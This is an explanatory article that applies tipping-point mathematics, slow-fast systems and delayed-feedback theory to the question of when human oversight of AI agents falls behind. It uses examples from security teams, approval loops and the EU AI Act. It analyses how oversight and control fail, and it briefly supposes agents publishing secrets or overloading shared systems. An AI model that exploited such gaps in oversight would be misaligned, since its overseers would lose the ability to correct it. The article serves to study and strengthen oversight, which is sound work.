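# When oversight institutions are too slow for the systems they govern

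## What it takes for oversight to keep up

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does, judging whether it creates a risk, and correcting or stopping it if so. Both an employee who approves a program's proposed action and a parliament that writes rules for the company behind the program do this work. It takes time, which has become a pressing constraint with the spread of AI agents. Agents pursue a goal through long chains of their own actions, such as writing and running code or buying goods, and can take thousands of these actions before a person has finished reviewing one.

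The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this concern in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). People keep control by acting, seeing the result and adjusting, but with a machine that handles data faster than they can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of the essay's examples, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt on a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An off switch would not have helped, since the owner had no reason to use it until the bottles had piled up.

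Slow oversight can fail in two ways. It may trail behind events, always somewhat out of date but still moving in the right direction, or it may abruptly stop following them. Mathematicians have worked out when each happens in simple models, often with the climate in mind. Their theorems hold for the equations in those models, but it takes evidence to show that a security team or a parliament behaves the same way, and often there is only an analogy.

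### Three oversight loops

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then monitor what the intervention did. For questions of timing, three steps are enough: someone notices a problem (detection), someone chooses a response (decision), and the response changes what the system does (effect). According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for this to work a human reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene, and a way for the intervention to change what happens. Without these, the reviewer's approval becomes largely a formality.

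The fastest loop is a person approving a single action. Detection is easy because the agent's request appears on the person's screen. The decision takes seconds or minutes and has an immediate effect. Because the agent waits for the answer, the approver cannot fall behind it, but the strain can lead to hurried approvals or pressure to require fewer of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, warns that it decays into rubber-stamping at high volume, and considers it impossible for every action of an agent on a long task. Many organisations still limit their agents to a few steps between interventions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use across 26 domains, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The figure is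 in steps, so it does not show how quickly people responded.

Incident response is slower. A team learns from logs, alerts or an outside complaint that something has gone wrong, works out the cause, and then revokes access, restores an earlier version or shuts the system down. Gaube and colleagues describe a "systemic" layer of oversight that overlaps with this work, in which developers look for patterns across many tasks, often using data from days or weeks of operation. Even a quick response may have no effect. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that an emergency stop with set triggers works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and that restoring an earlier state works only if a safe one exists. There may be no safe state to restore once an agent has sent money or published a secret.

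The slowest loop is the making of rules. Detection here means the gradual build-up of evidence that a kind of system does harm, decision means drafting, negotiation and a vote, and the effect arrives when the duties apply and companies comply. The European Union's AI Act gives a sense of the time involved. The Act began as a proposal in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, partly because the technical standards behind those duties were late. From proposal to the earlier of those dates is more than six and a half years, and AI agents came into wide use in the meantime. (The deadlines that some laws set for reporting incidents speed up detection, and do little for the speed of rule-making.)

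A slow oversight process can set the rules for a faster one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses security decisions that cannot wait for a person, such as isolating a computer while data is leaking from it. It proposes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides in advance which actions the machine may take without waiting for approval, and includes only those that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. Oversight can still fall behind, because the envelope can go out of date as agents take on new kinds of work.

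### The simplest model of falling behind

A thermometer in a pan of water illustrates most of the terms. Its reading is the state of the system, and the water temperature is the driver, the outside condition that the reading follows. If the water stays at 40 degrees, the reading settles at 40 and returns there after a disturbance, so 40 is a stable equilibrium. If the water warms, the equilibrium moves and the reading trails behind it by an amount called the lag. The response time is how long the thermometer takes to close most of the gap after a sudden change. The margin is the largest error the cook can tolerate without spoiling the food.

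Write x for the state and λ for the driver. The simplest follower obeys

dx/dt = k(λ − x)

so that x moves towards λ at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. The constant k sets how strong the correction is, and 1/k is the response time: after a single jump in the driver, the state closes about 63% of the gap in that time and 95% in three times as long. Now let the driver rise steadily at rate r. The lag L = λ − x grows by r per unit of time and shrinks by kL, which gives dL/dt = r − kL. Growth and shrinkage balance when L = r/k, and the lag settles there whatever its starting value.

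Suppose a security team prepares defences against known methods of attack. The driver is the number of methods in circulation, and the state is the number the team can stop. Two new methods appear every day, and each day the team deals with a tenth of those it can't yet stop, which makes its response time 10 days. A team that starts fully up to date falls behind at first, because a tenth of a small backlog is less than two. Once the backlog reaches 20, the team clears two methods a day, as many as arrive, and the lag stays at 20.

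Whether a permanent lag of 20 is a problem depends on how many open methods of attack the organisation can tolerate. If it can tolerate 30, the lag is harmless as long as the pace holds. With a limit of 15, the number of open methods becomes too high after about two weeks, even though the team has not slowed down and the attackers have not sped up.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues work out the general version in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011). They call the margin a "tipping radius", R, and show that a follower with a single state variable stays inside it if r/k is less than R. When the driver moves unevenly, it is enough for its fastest rate so far to satisfy the condition. Equivalently, the response time, 1/k, must be shorter than R/r, the time the equilibrium takes to drift by one margin. The security team's response time is 10 days in both cases, while the drift takes 15 days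 in the harmless case and 7.5 in the harmful one. Comparing only the speeds of overseer and overseen leaves out the margin, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

An exponentially growing driver is harder to keep up with. If an overseer has a response time of one year and the driver doubles every year, the overseer stays about nine months out of date. The gap between them is always 41% of the driver's current level, so it also doubles every year and eventually exceeds any fixed margin.

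The linear follower never tips, however far it lags. Its correction strengthens in proportion to the gap, so for any steady rate of change in the driver there is a lag at which the correction matches that rate, and if the driver stops, the gap closes. Ashwin and colleagues do say that a follower "tips" when it reaches the radius R, but the equation itself has no such threshold. R is an assumption they add, and they regard the model as unphysical beyond it. Proportional correction is a generous assumption for an institution. A team that cleared a tenth of its list each day would have to clear 100 items a day when 1,000 were outstanding, and no team of fixed size can keep that up for long.

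### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Writers on law and technology named these difficulties long before AI agents. The pacing problem is the tendency of law to trail the technology it governs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) depict the same mismatch as an exponential curve of capability pulling away from a straight line of institutional oversight. The picture is conceptual, not measured, and the shape of the lower line matters because oversight that responded linearly to exponentially growing capability would itself grow exponentially, though it would remain behind.

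Oversight can lag behind technology without failing, because some laws need little revision when technology changes. In the analysis by Ashwin and colleagues, the speed of the moving equilibrium has to stay small. That speed is the driver's rate of change multiplied by how far the equilibrium shifts for each unit of change in the driver. By analogy, a broad duty to keep a system under effective human control may fit next year's agents about as well as this year's, while a rule tied to one technical detail can quickly become outdated. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply above a set amount of computing power used in training. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which may make such thresholds less effective. However, broad duties leave companies and courts to work out what they require.

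The Collingridge dilemma is that while a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know the harms, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the original statement from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology. Waiting for evidence lengthens the follower's response time. If the security team's response time doubled from 10 days to 20 while new attacks kept arriving at the same rate, its lag would settle at 40 instead of 20, beyond even the comfortable margin of 30.

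Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, conclude that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves. They draw an analogy to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before anyone has full information and may do little once the disease is everywhere. The analogy is persuasive for harms that spread, but much less so for local, repairable harms. Policymakers who act too early may also entrench measures that do not work, which is why Bengio and colleagues speak of an "evidence dilemma". Collingridge's own remedies, as Genus and Stirling recount them, were mostly ways of making mistakes survivable. They include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error (in effect, a wider margin), and preferring decisions that people can easily correct later (in effect,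 a shorter response time).

### Three kinds of tipping

The linear follower leaves out the possibility that correction can fail abruptly. Scientists call this kind of abrupt change "tipping", and Ashwin and colleagues distinguish three causes. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the driver passes a threshold at which the equilibrium disappears or stops being stable, so the system would leave it however slowly the driver moved. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks knock the system away from an equilibrium that remains stable. In rate-induced tipping, the equilibrium exists and stays stable at every value of the driver, but it moves too fast for the system to follow. Real systems can combine these causes. The classification has become common in climate science, and *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020), a review of that field, adopts it.

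A child following a parent through a crowd shows the rate-induced kind. Wherever the parent stops, the child can catch up and be safe. When the parent speeds up a little, the child falls behind and hurries, much as the linear follower would. But the child steers by sight, so if the parent walks faster than some critical rate, the gap grows until the child can no longer see the parent and has nothing left to follow.

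## Rate-induced tipping: how a system loses a moving equilibrium

Rate-induced tipping can occur only if the system's correction strengthens with the lag up to a point and then weakens, as it does for the child in the crowd. The linear follower can't tip this way because its correction keeps strengthening as the lag grows.

### A correction that weakens

Ashwin and colleagues built a prototype from about the simplest equation that behaves this way:

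dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with dλ/dt = r

Here x is the state, λ is the driver, which rises at the steady rate r, and μ is a positive constant. If λ is held fixed, the state stops changing where (x + λ)² equals μ, at x = −λ − √μ and x = −λ + √μ. The lower value is a stable equilibrium because a state slightly above it falls and a state slightly below it rises. The upper value is an unstable equilibrium and acts as a threshold. A state just below it returns to the stable equilibrium, while a state just above it grows without limit. When λ rises, both equilibria decrease and stay 2√μ apart. The stable equilibrium is equally stable at every value of λ, so no level of λ can cause tipping by itself.

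To see what the speed of λ does, let y = x + λ, which is the position of the state relative to the moving pair. Adding the two rates of change gives

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

and λ has dropped out. If r is less than μ, y has a stable resting point at −√(μ − r) and an unstable one at +√(μ − r). A state at the stable resting point follows its moving equilibrium with a constant lag of √μ − √(μ − r). As r increases, the two resting points approach each other, and at r = μ they merge at y = 0. Once r exceeds μ, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so the state escapes upwards from any starting position. The critical rate is therefore μ.

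The lag shows why. Set μ = 1 and let g be the distance of the state above its stable equilibrium. Then

dg/dt = r − g(2 − g)

The linear follower's equation was dL/dt = r − kL, so only the correction differs. The new correction, g(2 − g), grows from zero to a maximum of 1 when the lag is 1, then shrinks to zero at the threshold, where the lag is 2. Beyond the threshold, it pushes the state away from the equilibrium. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes the general mechanism as a competition between restoration towards the current equilibrium and the drift of that equilibrium. In the prototype, restoration can never exceed 1, so the system always loses an equilibrium that keeps drifting faster than that.

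The size of the lag gives little warning of tipping. A driver moving at 0.75 produces a steady lag of 0.5, and one moving at 0.99 produces a steady lag of 0.9, still less than half the distance to the threshold. At 1.01 there is no steady lag. The gap between following and tipping is similarly narrow in a one-variable model of the Earth's average temperature in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). As two of the model's parameters shift along an S-shaped curve, the temperature follows its equilibrium if the curve's rate constant is 0.16 per year and tips if it is 0.18. The critical value is about 0.175.

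A linear estimate would greatly overstate the safe rate of change here. Near the equilibrium, the prototype behaves like a linear follower with k = 2, and the threshold is 2 units away. Requiring r/k to be smaller than that margin would give a limit of r = 4, four times the true critical rate. Ashwin and colleagues explain that the linear model overestimates the limit because the attraction weakens with distance. Anyone who timed a system's recovery from small disturbances could make the same mistake, even if they knew exactly how far away its threshold was.

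The critical rate also depends on the system's initial lag. A system that starts with a lag of 1 or less can follow any driver slower than 1. The limit falls to 0.75 for an initial lag of 1.5, and to 0.36 for a lag of 1.8. A system can therefore lose track of a driver just after a shock, even if it could have followed the same driver from rest.

### When the driver stops

A driver that rises forever is a convenient fiction. Suppose instead that λ rises at a steady rate above 1, and then stops. The state starts at its stable equilibrium, y = −1. After the driver stops, the equation is dy/dt = y² − 1 again, so the state returns to equilibrium if y is still below 1 and escapes if y has passed 1. What matters is whether the ramp lasts long enough to carry y from −1 to 1. Solving the equation for y gives the time this takes:

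T = (2/√(r − 1)) × arctan(1/√(r − 1))

Over that time the driver moves a distance of rT, which is the total shift needed to tip the system.

| Rate of the driver, r | Time to reach the threshold | Total shift needed to tip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.15 |
| Instant jump | 0 | 2 |

The system can tip only if the rate exceeds 1 and the total shift is at least 2. With a smaller shift, the old equilibrium is still on the safe side of the new threshold when the driver stops, so the system recovers however fast the driver moved. Beyond these limits, the outcome depends on both rate and shift. At r = 2, a ramp that stops after a shift of 3 leaves y at about 0.87, and the state slowly recovers. If the ramp continues to 3.3, the system tips.

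A system can therefore survive exceeding the critical rate if the excess does not last. The critical rate for a steady driver shows whether a system can follow indefinitely, so it may be the wrong test for a temporary burst of change. Looking only at the size of the change would be just as misleading, because a shift of 8 is harmless at a rate of 1.1 but causes tipping at a rate of 2.

The shape of the ramp also matters. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) studies the same prototype with a driver that speeds up and slows down smoothly over a total shift of 3. The system tips only if the driver's peak speed exceeds 3, which is three times the critical rate for a driver that keeps moving at a steady speed. If the driver covers the same distance at constant speed, a rate of about 2.2 is enough, because the driver then has no slow phase at either end.

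Ritchie and Sieber picture the system's state as a particle in a well that keeps its shape but moves sideways. The faster the well moves, the further the particle climbs up its side. If the well moves only slightly too fast, the particle lingers near the rim and visibly escapes only as the well is coming to rest. Someone watching the well slow down could easily conclude that the system had survived. The usual early-warning signals also arrive late.

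### Edge states and moving thresholds

The prototype has one state variable and a convenient formula. In *Rate-Induced Tipping*, Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023) develop a theory for systems with any number of variables, provided that the driver eventually settles at a constant value. They call the system under these final, fixed conditions the future limit system. The question is which of its stable states the original system reaches.

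A threshold separates the destinations, and an edge state lies on it. The threshold is like a mountain ridge between two valleys. A ball released to one side of the ridge rolls into the valley on that side, while a ball balanced exactly on the ridge line rolls along it to its lowest point, the pass. The pass is the edge state, because it attracts balls along the ridge and repels them toward either valley. The prototype has no room for a ridge line, so its unstable equilibrium is both the threshold and the edge state.

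While the driver moves, the threshold moves too, and its position at any moment can be defined in two ways. The first is where the threshold would be if the driver stopped immediately. The second is the line between states that will eventually tip and those that won't, given the driver's future motion. The two nearly coincide for a slow driver, as Wieczorek and colleagues prove, but they differ more for a faster one. If the prototype's driver keeps moving at 0.75, a state with a lag of 1.6 will eventually tip, although it would recover if the driver stopped immediately.

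In general, the critical rate is the rate of change in the driver at which the system ends exactly on the edge state, like a ball that comes to rest on the pass. A slightly different rate sends it down one side or the other. When the same change happens slowly enough, the system ends at the stable state it has been following. Researchers can find a model's critical rate by running the change at various speeds and narrowing the gap between those that tip the system and those that do not.

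Wieczorek and colleagues prove that a system will follow its equilibrium as closely as one likes if the driver changes slowly enough, provided that the equilibrium stays stable along the driver's whole path and the system starts in the region from which it would reach that equilibrium. They also prove that tipping is possible if the equilibrium at one moment lies beyond a later position of the threshold. The prototype meets this condition once the driver's total shift exceeds 2, because when the driver is at 2, the threshold is at x = −1, where the equilibrium was when the driver was at 0.

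The second result guarantees only that some timing of the same change causes tipping, and that timing may require speeding up one part of the path more than another. The condition fails when every earlier equilibrium stays on the safe side of every later threshold. This rules out tipping in systems with one variable, but not in systems with two or more, because the state may swing outwards before it settles.

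Tipping also depends on the direction of change. If λ falls instead of rising in the prototype, the state lags on the side of its equilibrium away from the threshold, and the correction strengthens without limit as the lag grows, so the system can follow its equilibrium however fast λ falls. A system's ability to absorb rapid growth in the driver is therefore no evidence that it can absorb a rapid decline, or the reverse.

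Wieczorek and colleagues call tipping irreversible if the system moves to a different stable state and stays there, and reversible if it makes a large excursion and then returns. They mention a type of nerve cell that adapts to a slowly rising voltage, even a very high one, but fires if the voltage rises quickly enough. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) models an irreversible case, in which a population keeps up with its shifting habitat if the shift is slow enough but goes extinct if it is too fast.

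For the theorems to apply, the system must obey smooth equations whose driver follows a given path and approaches its final value exponentially fast. The equilibrium must exist and remain stable throughout, or the failure may be bifurcation-induced. Most importantly, the system must have a nonlinearity that creates a threshold. A stable linear system has no threshold because it draws every state back to its equilibrium. (A few systems tip even though their only equilibrium attracts every state, because a large gap in speed between fast and slow processes creates something close to a threshold.) Wieczorek and colleagues leave some cases open, including drivers that never settle, which makes the theory harder to apply to a technology with no foreseeable final state.

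### A dispute over what counts as tipping

Researchers first defined tipping as straying more than a set distance from the moving equilibrium. Under a later definition, a system that started at its equilibrium in the distant past tips if it fails to reach the equilibrium's final position. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, object that neither definition works for a driver that grows forever.

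Their counterexample is the linear follower with an exponentially growing driver, the same combination as the overseer who is always nine months out of date. The lag grows without limit, so under either definition the system tips at every positive growth rate. Yet its behaviour doesn't change abruptly at any of those rates. Wherever the system starts, it converges on the same path, which moves with the driver but stays behind it. Similarly, the lag of the prototype with an endless ramp never closes, even at a tiny rate, so the later definition counts it as tipping at rates far below the critical rate at which its behaviour changes.

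Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau propose defining tipping by the path the system would be on if it had always been running, instead of by the moving equilibrium. Tipping occurs at the rate at which nearby states stop converging on that path. For one-variable systems whose driver settles, earlier work by Kuehn and Longo shows that this definition agrees with the more recent of the older ones, under some technical assumptions. When Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau wrote, it was not known whether the two agree for systems with more variables.

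One of their examples also shows that a system can tip and still follow its driver. It has two stable equilibria, 2 units apart, which move together. Above a critical rate of about 0.38, a system near the upper equilibrium can no longer keep up and drops towards the lower one. Just below that rate, its lag behind the upper equilibrium is about 0.42. Just above it, the system ends up moving as fast as before, but with a lag of about 2.15, roughly five times as large.

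Two years later, Wieczorek and colleagues kept the end-point definition for drivers that settle, where the objection about endless growth does not arise. They treat straying too far from the equilibrium as a separate, quantitative kind of failure, whose critical rate depends on the distance chosen. This distinction is useful for oversight because the two failures need different remedies. A regulator that falls ever further behind an exponentially growing industry may do great damage by exceeding its margin, but if it behaves like a linear follower, it will start to catch up as soon as the growth stops, so slowing the industry down is enough. A regulator that has crossed a threshold will not catch up unless someone also rebuilds its capacity to respond.

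### When there is no single critical rate

In the prototype, a system that starts at its equilibrium is safe at every rate below the critical one. But Wang, Zheng and Altmann (2026), in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, find systems in which safe and unsafe rates alternate in a fractal pattern that stays intricate at every scale. Such systems have infinitely many critical rates.

The cause lies in the threshold of the final, settled system. If that threshold is fractal rather than smooth, a state near it can wander chaotically for a long time before going one way or the other. Wang and colleagues add two conditions: the original equilibrium must lie outside the region from which the system would reach the final one, and the state must shift continuously as the driver's rate changes. Varying the rate then moves the state across the fractal threshold many times. Their argument is numerical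 and heuristic rather than a proof, but the same pattern appears in all three systems they test.

The first is a simple rule that updates one number step by step. With a fixed total shift in the driver, the system always follows at rates below 0.771 and always tips at rates above 1.073. Between those rates, the outcomes are so finely mixed that two rates near 0.962 that differ by one billionth lead to opposite results. The mixed range is far wider for a damped pendulum under a periodic force, which may follow or tip at any rate between about 0.04 and 13.2 as the force rises from zero to its final strength.

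Better measurement helps surprisingly little. In the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example of chaos, the critical rates form a set with a fractal dimension of about 0.66, so measuring the driver's rate ten times more precisely only roughly halves the share of rates whose outcome remains uncertain. But when Wang and colleagues chose different final parameters for the same map, both the threshold and the transition between following and tipping were smooth.

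According to *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019), a system can have several critical rates when rate-induced and bifurcation-induced tipping interact. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reviews systems that oscillate or behave chaotically before the driver changes. In these systems, a range of tipping probabilities can replace the sharp critical rate, and a faster change may be less likely to cause tipping than a slower one.

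The systems that Wang and colleagues study still have a lowest critical rate, below which the system always follows its moving equilibrium, so a cautious limit on the rate of change is still possible. But coping with one fast change does not show that a system can cope with every slower one. An organisation that came through a sudden surge in its workload may have been lucky with the timing.

### Applying the theory to an institution

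None of these theorems implies that a security team or a regulator can tip. To argue that one can, an analyst has to match each part of the model to something in the institution, beginning with the driver. "AI progress" is too vague a driver, because a team that reviews agents' actions may face a rising number of actions, a rising share of difficult ones, or new kinds of action that its rules don't cover. Each can change at its own rate, and only a change that alters what counts as adequate oversight moves the equilibrium. The analyst also needs the driver's likely path, since a burst that ends and a trend that continues can have very different consequences even if their speed is the same.

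The follower needs an equally concrete description, such as the number of known attacks that a team can stop or the share of an agent's actions that its reviewers understand. It helps to ask where that quantity would settle if the driver stopped changing today. If it would never settle, perhaps because the institution responds only to scandals, there is no moving equilibrium to lose and the theory does not apply.

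The threshold is the hardest part to establish because it requires evidence of how the institution's rate of correction changes as its lag grows. Suppose the security team can clear at most five open attack methods a day, however long the list gets. The list grows for as long as six new methods appear each day, but it starts to shrink once fewer than five do. The team can therefore be overloaded without there being a threshold in the prototype's sense. Such a threshold exists only if, beyond some length, the list would grow even when no new methods appeared. That could happen if attackers used the open methods to disable the team's own tools, or if exhausted staff resigned faster than the team could replace them.

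Records of the team's workload could distinguish these cases if they include periods of heavy strain. Records from quiet periods show only the first part of the curve, where the prototype and a linear follower look alike.

Finally, the analyst should check whether the follower affects the driver. In the prototype, λ moves x but x does not affect λ. That assumption is reasonable for a plant in a warming climate but often wrong for oversight. An agent that waits for approval cannot get ahead of its approver, because the approver sets the pace. The influence can also work against the overseer, as when a company responds to a growing backlog by letting agents do more without review.

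In the prototype with μ = 1, the critical rate is 1 if the driver ignores the lag. If the driver slows down by 0.5 for every unit of lag, the critical initial rate rises to about 1.56. If the driver speeds up by 0.5 for every unit of lag, it falls to about 0.56. Both figures assume that the driver reacts to the lag immediately.

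## Slow overseers, fast systems and delayed feedback

When an overseer and the system it oversees influence each other, the outcome depends on the rate of change, how much faster one side moves than the other, and how old the overseer's information is by the time its response takes effect. A large difference in speed is often harmless, but old information is more dangerous because a correction based on it can itself cause the trouble.

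### Governing a fast system through a slow setting

Suppose managers meet weekly to adjust the spending limit of a group of purchasing agents, and the agents adapt to a new limit within about ten minutes. Mathematicians write such a slow-fast system as

dx/dt = f(x, y)

ε dy/dt = g(x, y)

Here x is the slow variable (the limit), y is the fast one (the agents' spending), and ε is the ratio of the fast response time to the slow one. With response times of ten minutes and a week, ε is about 0.001. Because ε is so small, y changes quickly unless g is close to zero. For each limit x, y may have a resting value h(x), where g is zero. These resting values form a curve, or a surface if there are more variables, called the critical manifold.

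Andrey Tikhonov proved in 1952 that the fast variable follows this curve closely if the resting value is stable at every setting of x and the fast variable starts near enough to be drawn to it. After a brief adjustment, y stays within a distance of order ε of h(x), so the error shrinks in proportion to ε. The slow variable then nearly obeys dx/dt = f(x, h(x)), which no longer contains y. Neil Fenichel added a geometric version in 1979. As *Characterizing Slow Exit and Entrance Points* (2012) describes it, the full system has a "slow manifold" within order ε of the critical manifold. The two manifolds have the same stability, and motion along the slow manifold approaches the simplified slow motion as ε shrinks.

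This helps a slow overseer. The agents now follow the limit, so the formula for the thermometer's lag, r/k, applies to their spending, with r as the speed at which the limit changes and k as the rate at which the agents adjust. If the managers raise the limit steadily by $1,000 a week, spending trails it by about $1. The managers don't need to match the agents' speed or know how spending settles. They do need to know where it settles, because the theorems guarantee only that it will, and it could settle at a harmful level.

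Some fast systems keep fluctuating instead of settling. If the fluctuation repeats regularly, a slow variable responds almost entirely to the fluctuation's average. The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* prove this for a variable that changes at a speed proportional to a small parameter ε. Replacing the fluctuation with its average over one cycle causes an error of order ε, for times of order 1/ε.

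A setting that managers adjust slowly also affects only average outcomes. Lowering the spending limit may halve the number of mistaken purchases in a month, but it can't reverse one that an agent has already made. That is tolerable if the harm comes from the total. If the harm from a single action can exceed the margin, as when an agent publishes a password, the managers need a safeguard that works as fast as the agents do.

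### Folds

Tikhonov's guarantee fails where a stable resting value disappears. This usually happens at a fold, where the critical manifold bends back on itself like the tip of a parabola. *Extending Discrete Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory to Non-Hyperbolic Points* (2023) describes the fold as the point separating an attracting branch of resting values from a repelling one. Beyond the fold, there is no resting value nearby.

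*A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (Hennessy, Popović and Sattar, 2026) describes slow-changing predators that control fast-breeding prey. With one choice of parameters, and in the model's own units, a predator density of 0.10 gives the prey a stable density of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.75, below which they die out. At 0.11, the stable density drops to about 0.93 and the threshold rises to 0.82. The two merge at a predator density of 0.1125. If predators stay above that level, the prey soon collapse to zero, however slowly the predators increased. Bringing the predators back to 0.10 does not help, because the prey are by then below their threshold.

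For the prey, this is bifurcation-induced tipping driven by predator density. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) proposes slow-fast theory as the natural way to define abrupt transitions. But the rate of change can also determine whether a system reaches a fold. Hennessy and colleagues let the habitat deteriorate steadily through a range in which coexistence is always stable. In one example, both populations survive if the habitat deteriorates more slowly than a critical rate of about 0.019, but reach the fold and die out if it deteriorates faster.

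The slow-fast approximation is also less accurate close to a fold. In a study of a vibration absorber, *Scaling law for the slow flow of an unstable mechanical system* (2025) notes that Fenichel's theorem fails at fold points and that behaviour there depends on ε^(1/3) and ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001 these are 0.1 and 0.01, so errors may be ten or a hundred times larger than elsewhere. The exact ratio also depends on constants that differ between systems.

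A group of AI agents would need some self-sustaining process to jump like this. Suppose a company gradually adds agents that share a database, and each agent repeats any request that goes unanswered for a minute. At first the database gets slightly slower. Once enough requests time out, the repeats keep it overloaded, and removing the most recently added agents may no longer clear the backlog. A weekly meeting about the number of agents is frequent enough to deal with the gradual slowdown, but far too slow for the jump.

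### A fast loop inside a slow one

Engineers often nest a fast control loop inside a slow one. A car's cruise control adjusts the engine many times a second to hold a speed, while the driver changes the desired speed every few minutes. As long as the cruise control settles well before the driver's next change, the driver can treat the car as if it went at the chosen speed. The "action envelope" for urgent security decisions has the same structure, with a machine acting quickly inside limits that a person sets in advance.

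Which corrections belong in the inner loop depends on how much delay each one tolerates. For a motor-driven machine, *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers* (2015) compares stiffness feedback, which resists displacement, with damping feedback, which resists motion. Stability is more sensitive to delay in the damping feedback. In simulations, a damping delay of 15 milliseconds left the machine significantly closer to oscillation than a delay of 1 millisecond. This favours computing the damping feedback next to the motor and leaving the stiffness feedback to a slower, more distant computer.

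When an inner control loop compensates well for damage, people outside it can fail to notice that the system is deteriorating. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a four-rotor drone with increasing damage to its propeller blades. With 10% damage, its flight path looked almost the same as an intact drone's because the controller was compensating. At 15%, the drone occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it did so consistently.

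The team then looked for a warning sign that did not require a model of the drone. They measured how closely each rotor-speed reading resembled the one before, a similarity that tends to increase when a system recovers more slowly from disturbances. Across 247 flights, this measure was higher for a damaged drone than for an intact one in an estimated 59% of comparisons at 10% damage and 76% at 15%. An outer supervisor could use this signal, but a single comparison at 10% damage is little better than chance. The signal also requires a baseline from healthy flight and does not show how close the drone is to losing control.

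### Harm that grows while the response is on its way

So far the slow side has been slow to change its settings, but has acted on current information. Now suppose that a response depends on how large a harm was some time ago. Let y be the size of the harm, such as the number of accounts an attacker controls. It grows at rate a, and a security team removes it at a rate proportional to its size τ earlier:

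dy/dt = a y − k y(t − τ)

Without the delay, the harm shrinks whenever k is greater than a. To see the effect of a delay, suppose that the harm is changing slowly, so that its earlier size was roughly y − τ dy/dt. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

(1 − kτ) dy/dt = −(k − a) y

The harm shrinks only if k is greater than a and kτ is less than 1, so aτ must also be less than 1. If a harm doubles every hour, a is about 0.69 per hour, so the delay τ must be shorter than 1.44 hours.

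This derivation is reliable only when k is just above a. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) shows that the same ceiling holds for corrections of any strength, and that stronger corrections tolerate less delay. The exact limit on the delay is arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²), which gives the following values for a harm that doubles hourly.

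| Strength of the correction, k | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| Barely above the growth rate | 87 minutes |
| 1.1 times the growth rate | 81 minutes |
| 2 times | 52 minutes |
| 5 times | 24 minutes |
| 10 times | 13 minutes |

The 87-minute ceiling is generous because it applies to a correction barely stronger than the growth, which would take an extremely long time to remove the harm. A team that wants to reduce the harm quickly needs a stronger correction (a larger k), and so has to respond much sooner.

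Organisations that act at regular meetings face a version of the same limit. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* shows that, in systems that change in steps, proportional feedback using a measurement τ steps old can stabilise growth only below a factor of 1 + 1/τ per step. A committee that meets weekly and works from figures one week old can therefore contain a harm only if the harm less than doubles each week. With figures four weeks old, the harm must grow by less than 25% a week.

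These limits do not apply to an emergency stop that ends the growth altogether. Such a stop can work after any delay if it reaches everything that is spreading, but the harm may already have exceeded the margin. Starting from one compromised account and doubling hourly, an attacker controls 1,024 accounts after ten hours. An organisation that can bear the loss of 1,000 has slightly less than ten hours to stop the attack. (Real growth also slows when it runs out of targets, which the equation ignores.)

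### Acting on a forecast

An overseer can relax the first limit by responding to a forecast. If a response takes three hours to have an effect and the harm doubles hourly, a team that counts 10 compromised accounts should prepare for 80, minus whatever its earlier responses will have removed by then. Kunisch and Rodrigues prove that once the first response takes effect, feedback based on an accurate forecast makes the system behave exactly as it would with no delay, so in principle any known delay is tolerable.

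The team must know how the harm grows, how long its responses take and which responses have yet to take effect. It must also keep updating the forecast. Kunisch and Rodrigues point out that a plan calculated once at the start would fail if it contained even a small error, because nothing would correct the error as it grew. With continual updates but imperfect estimates, the harm may not disappear, but it ends up within a range proportional to the estimation error.

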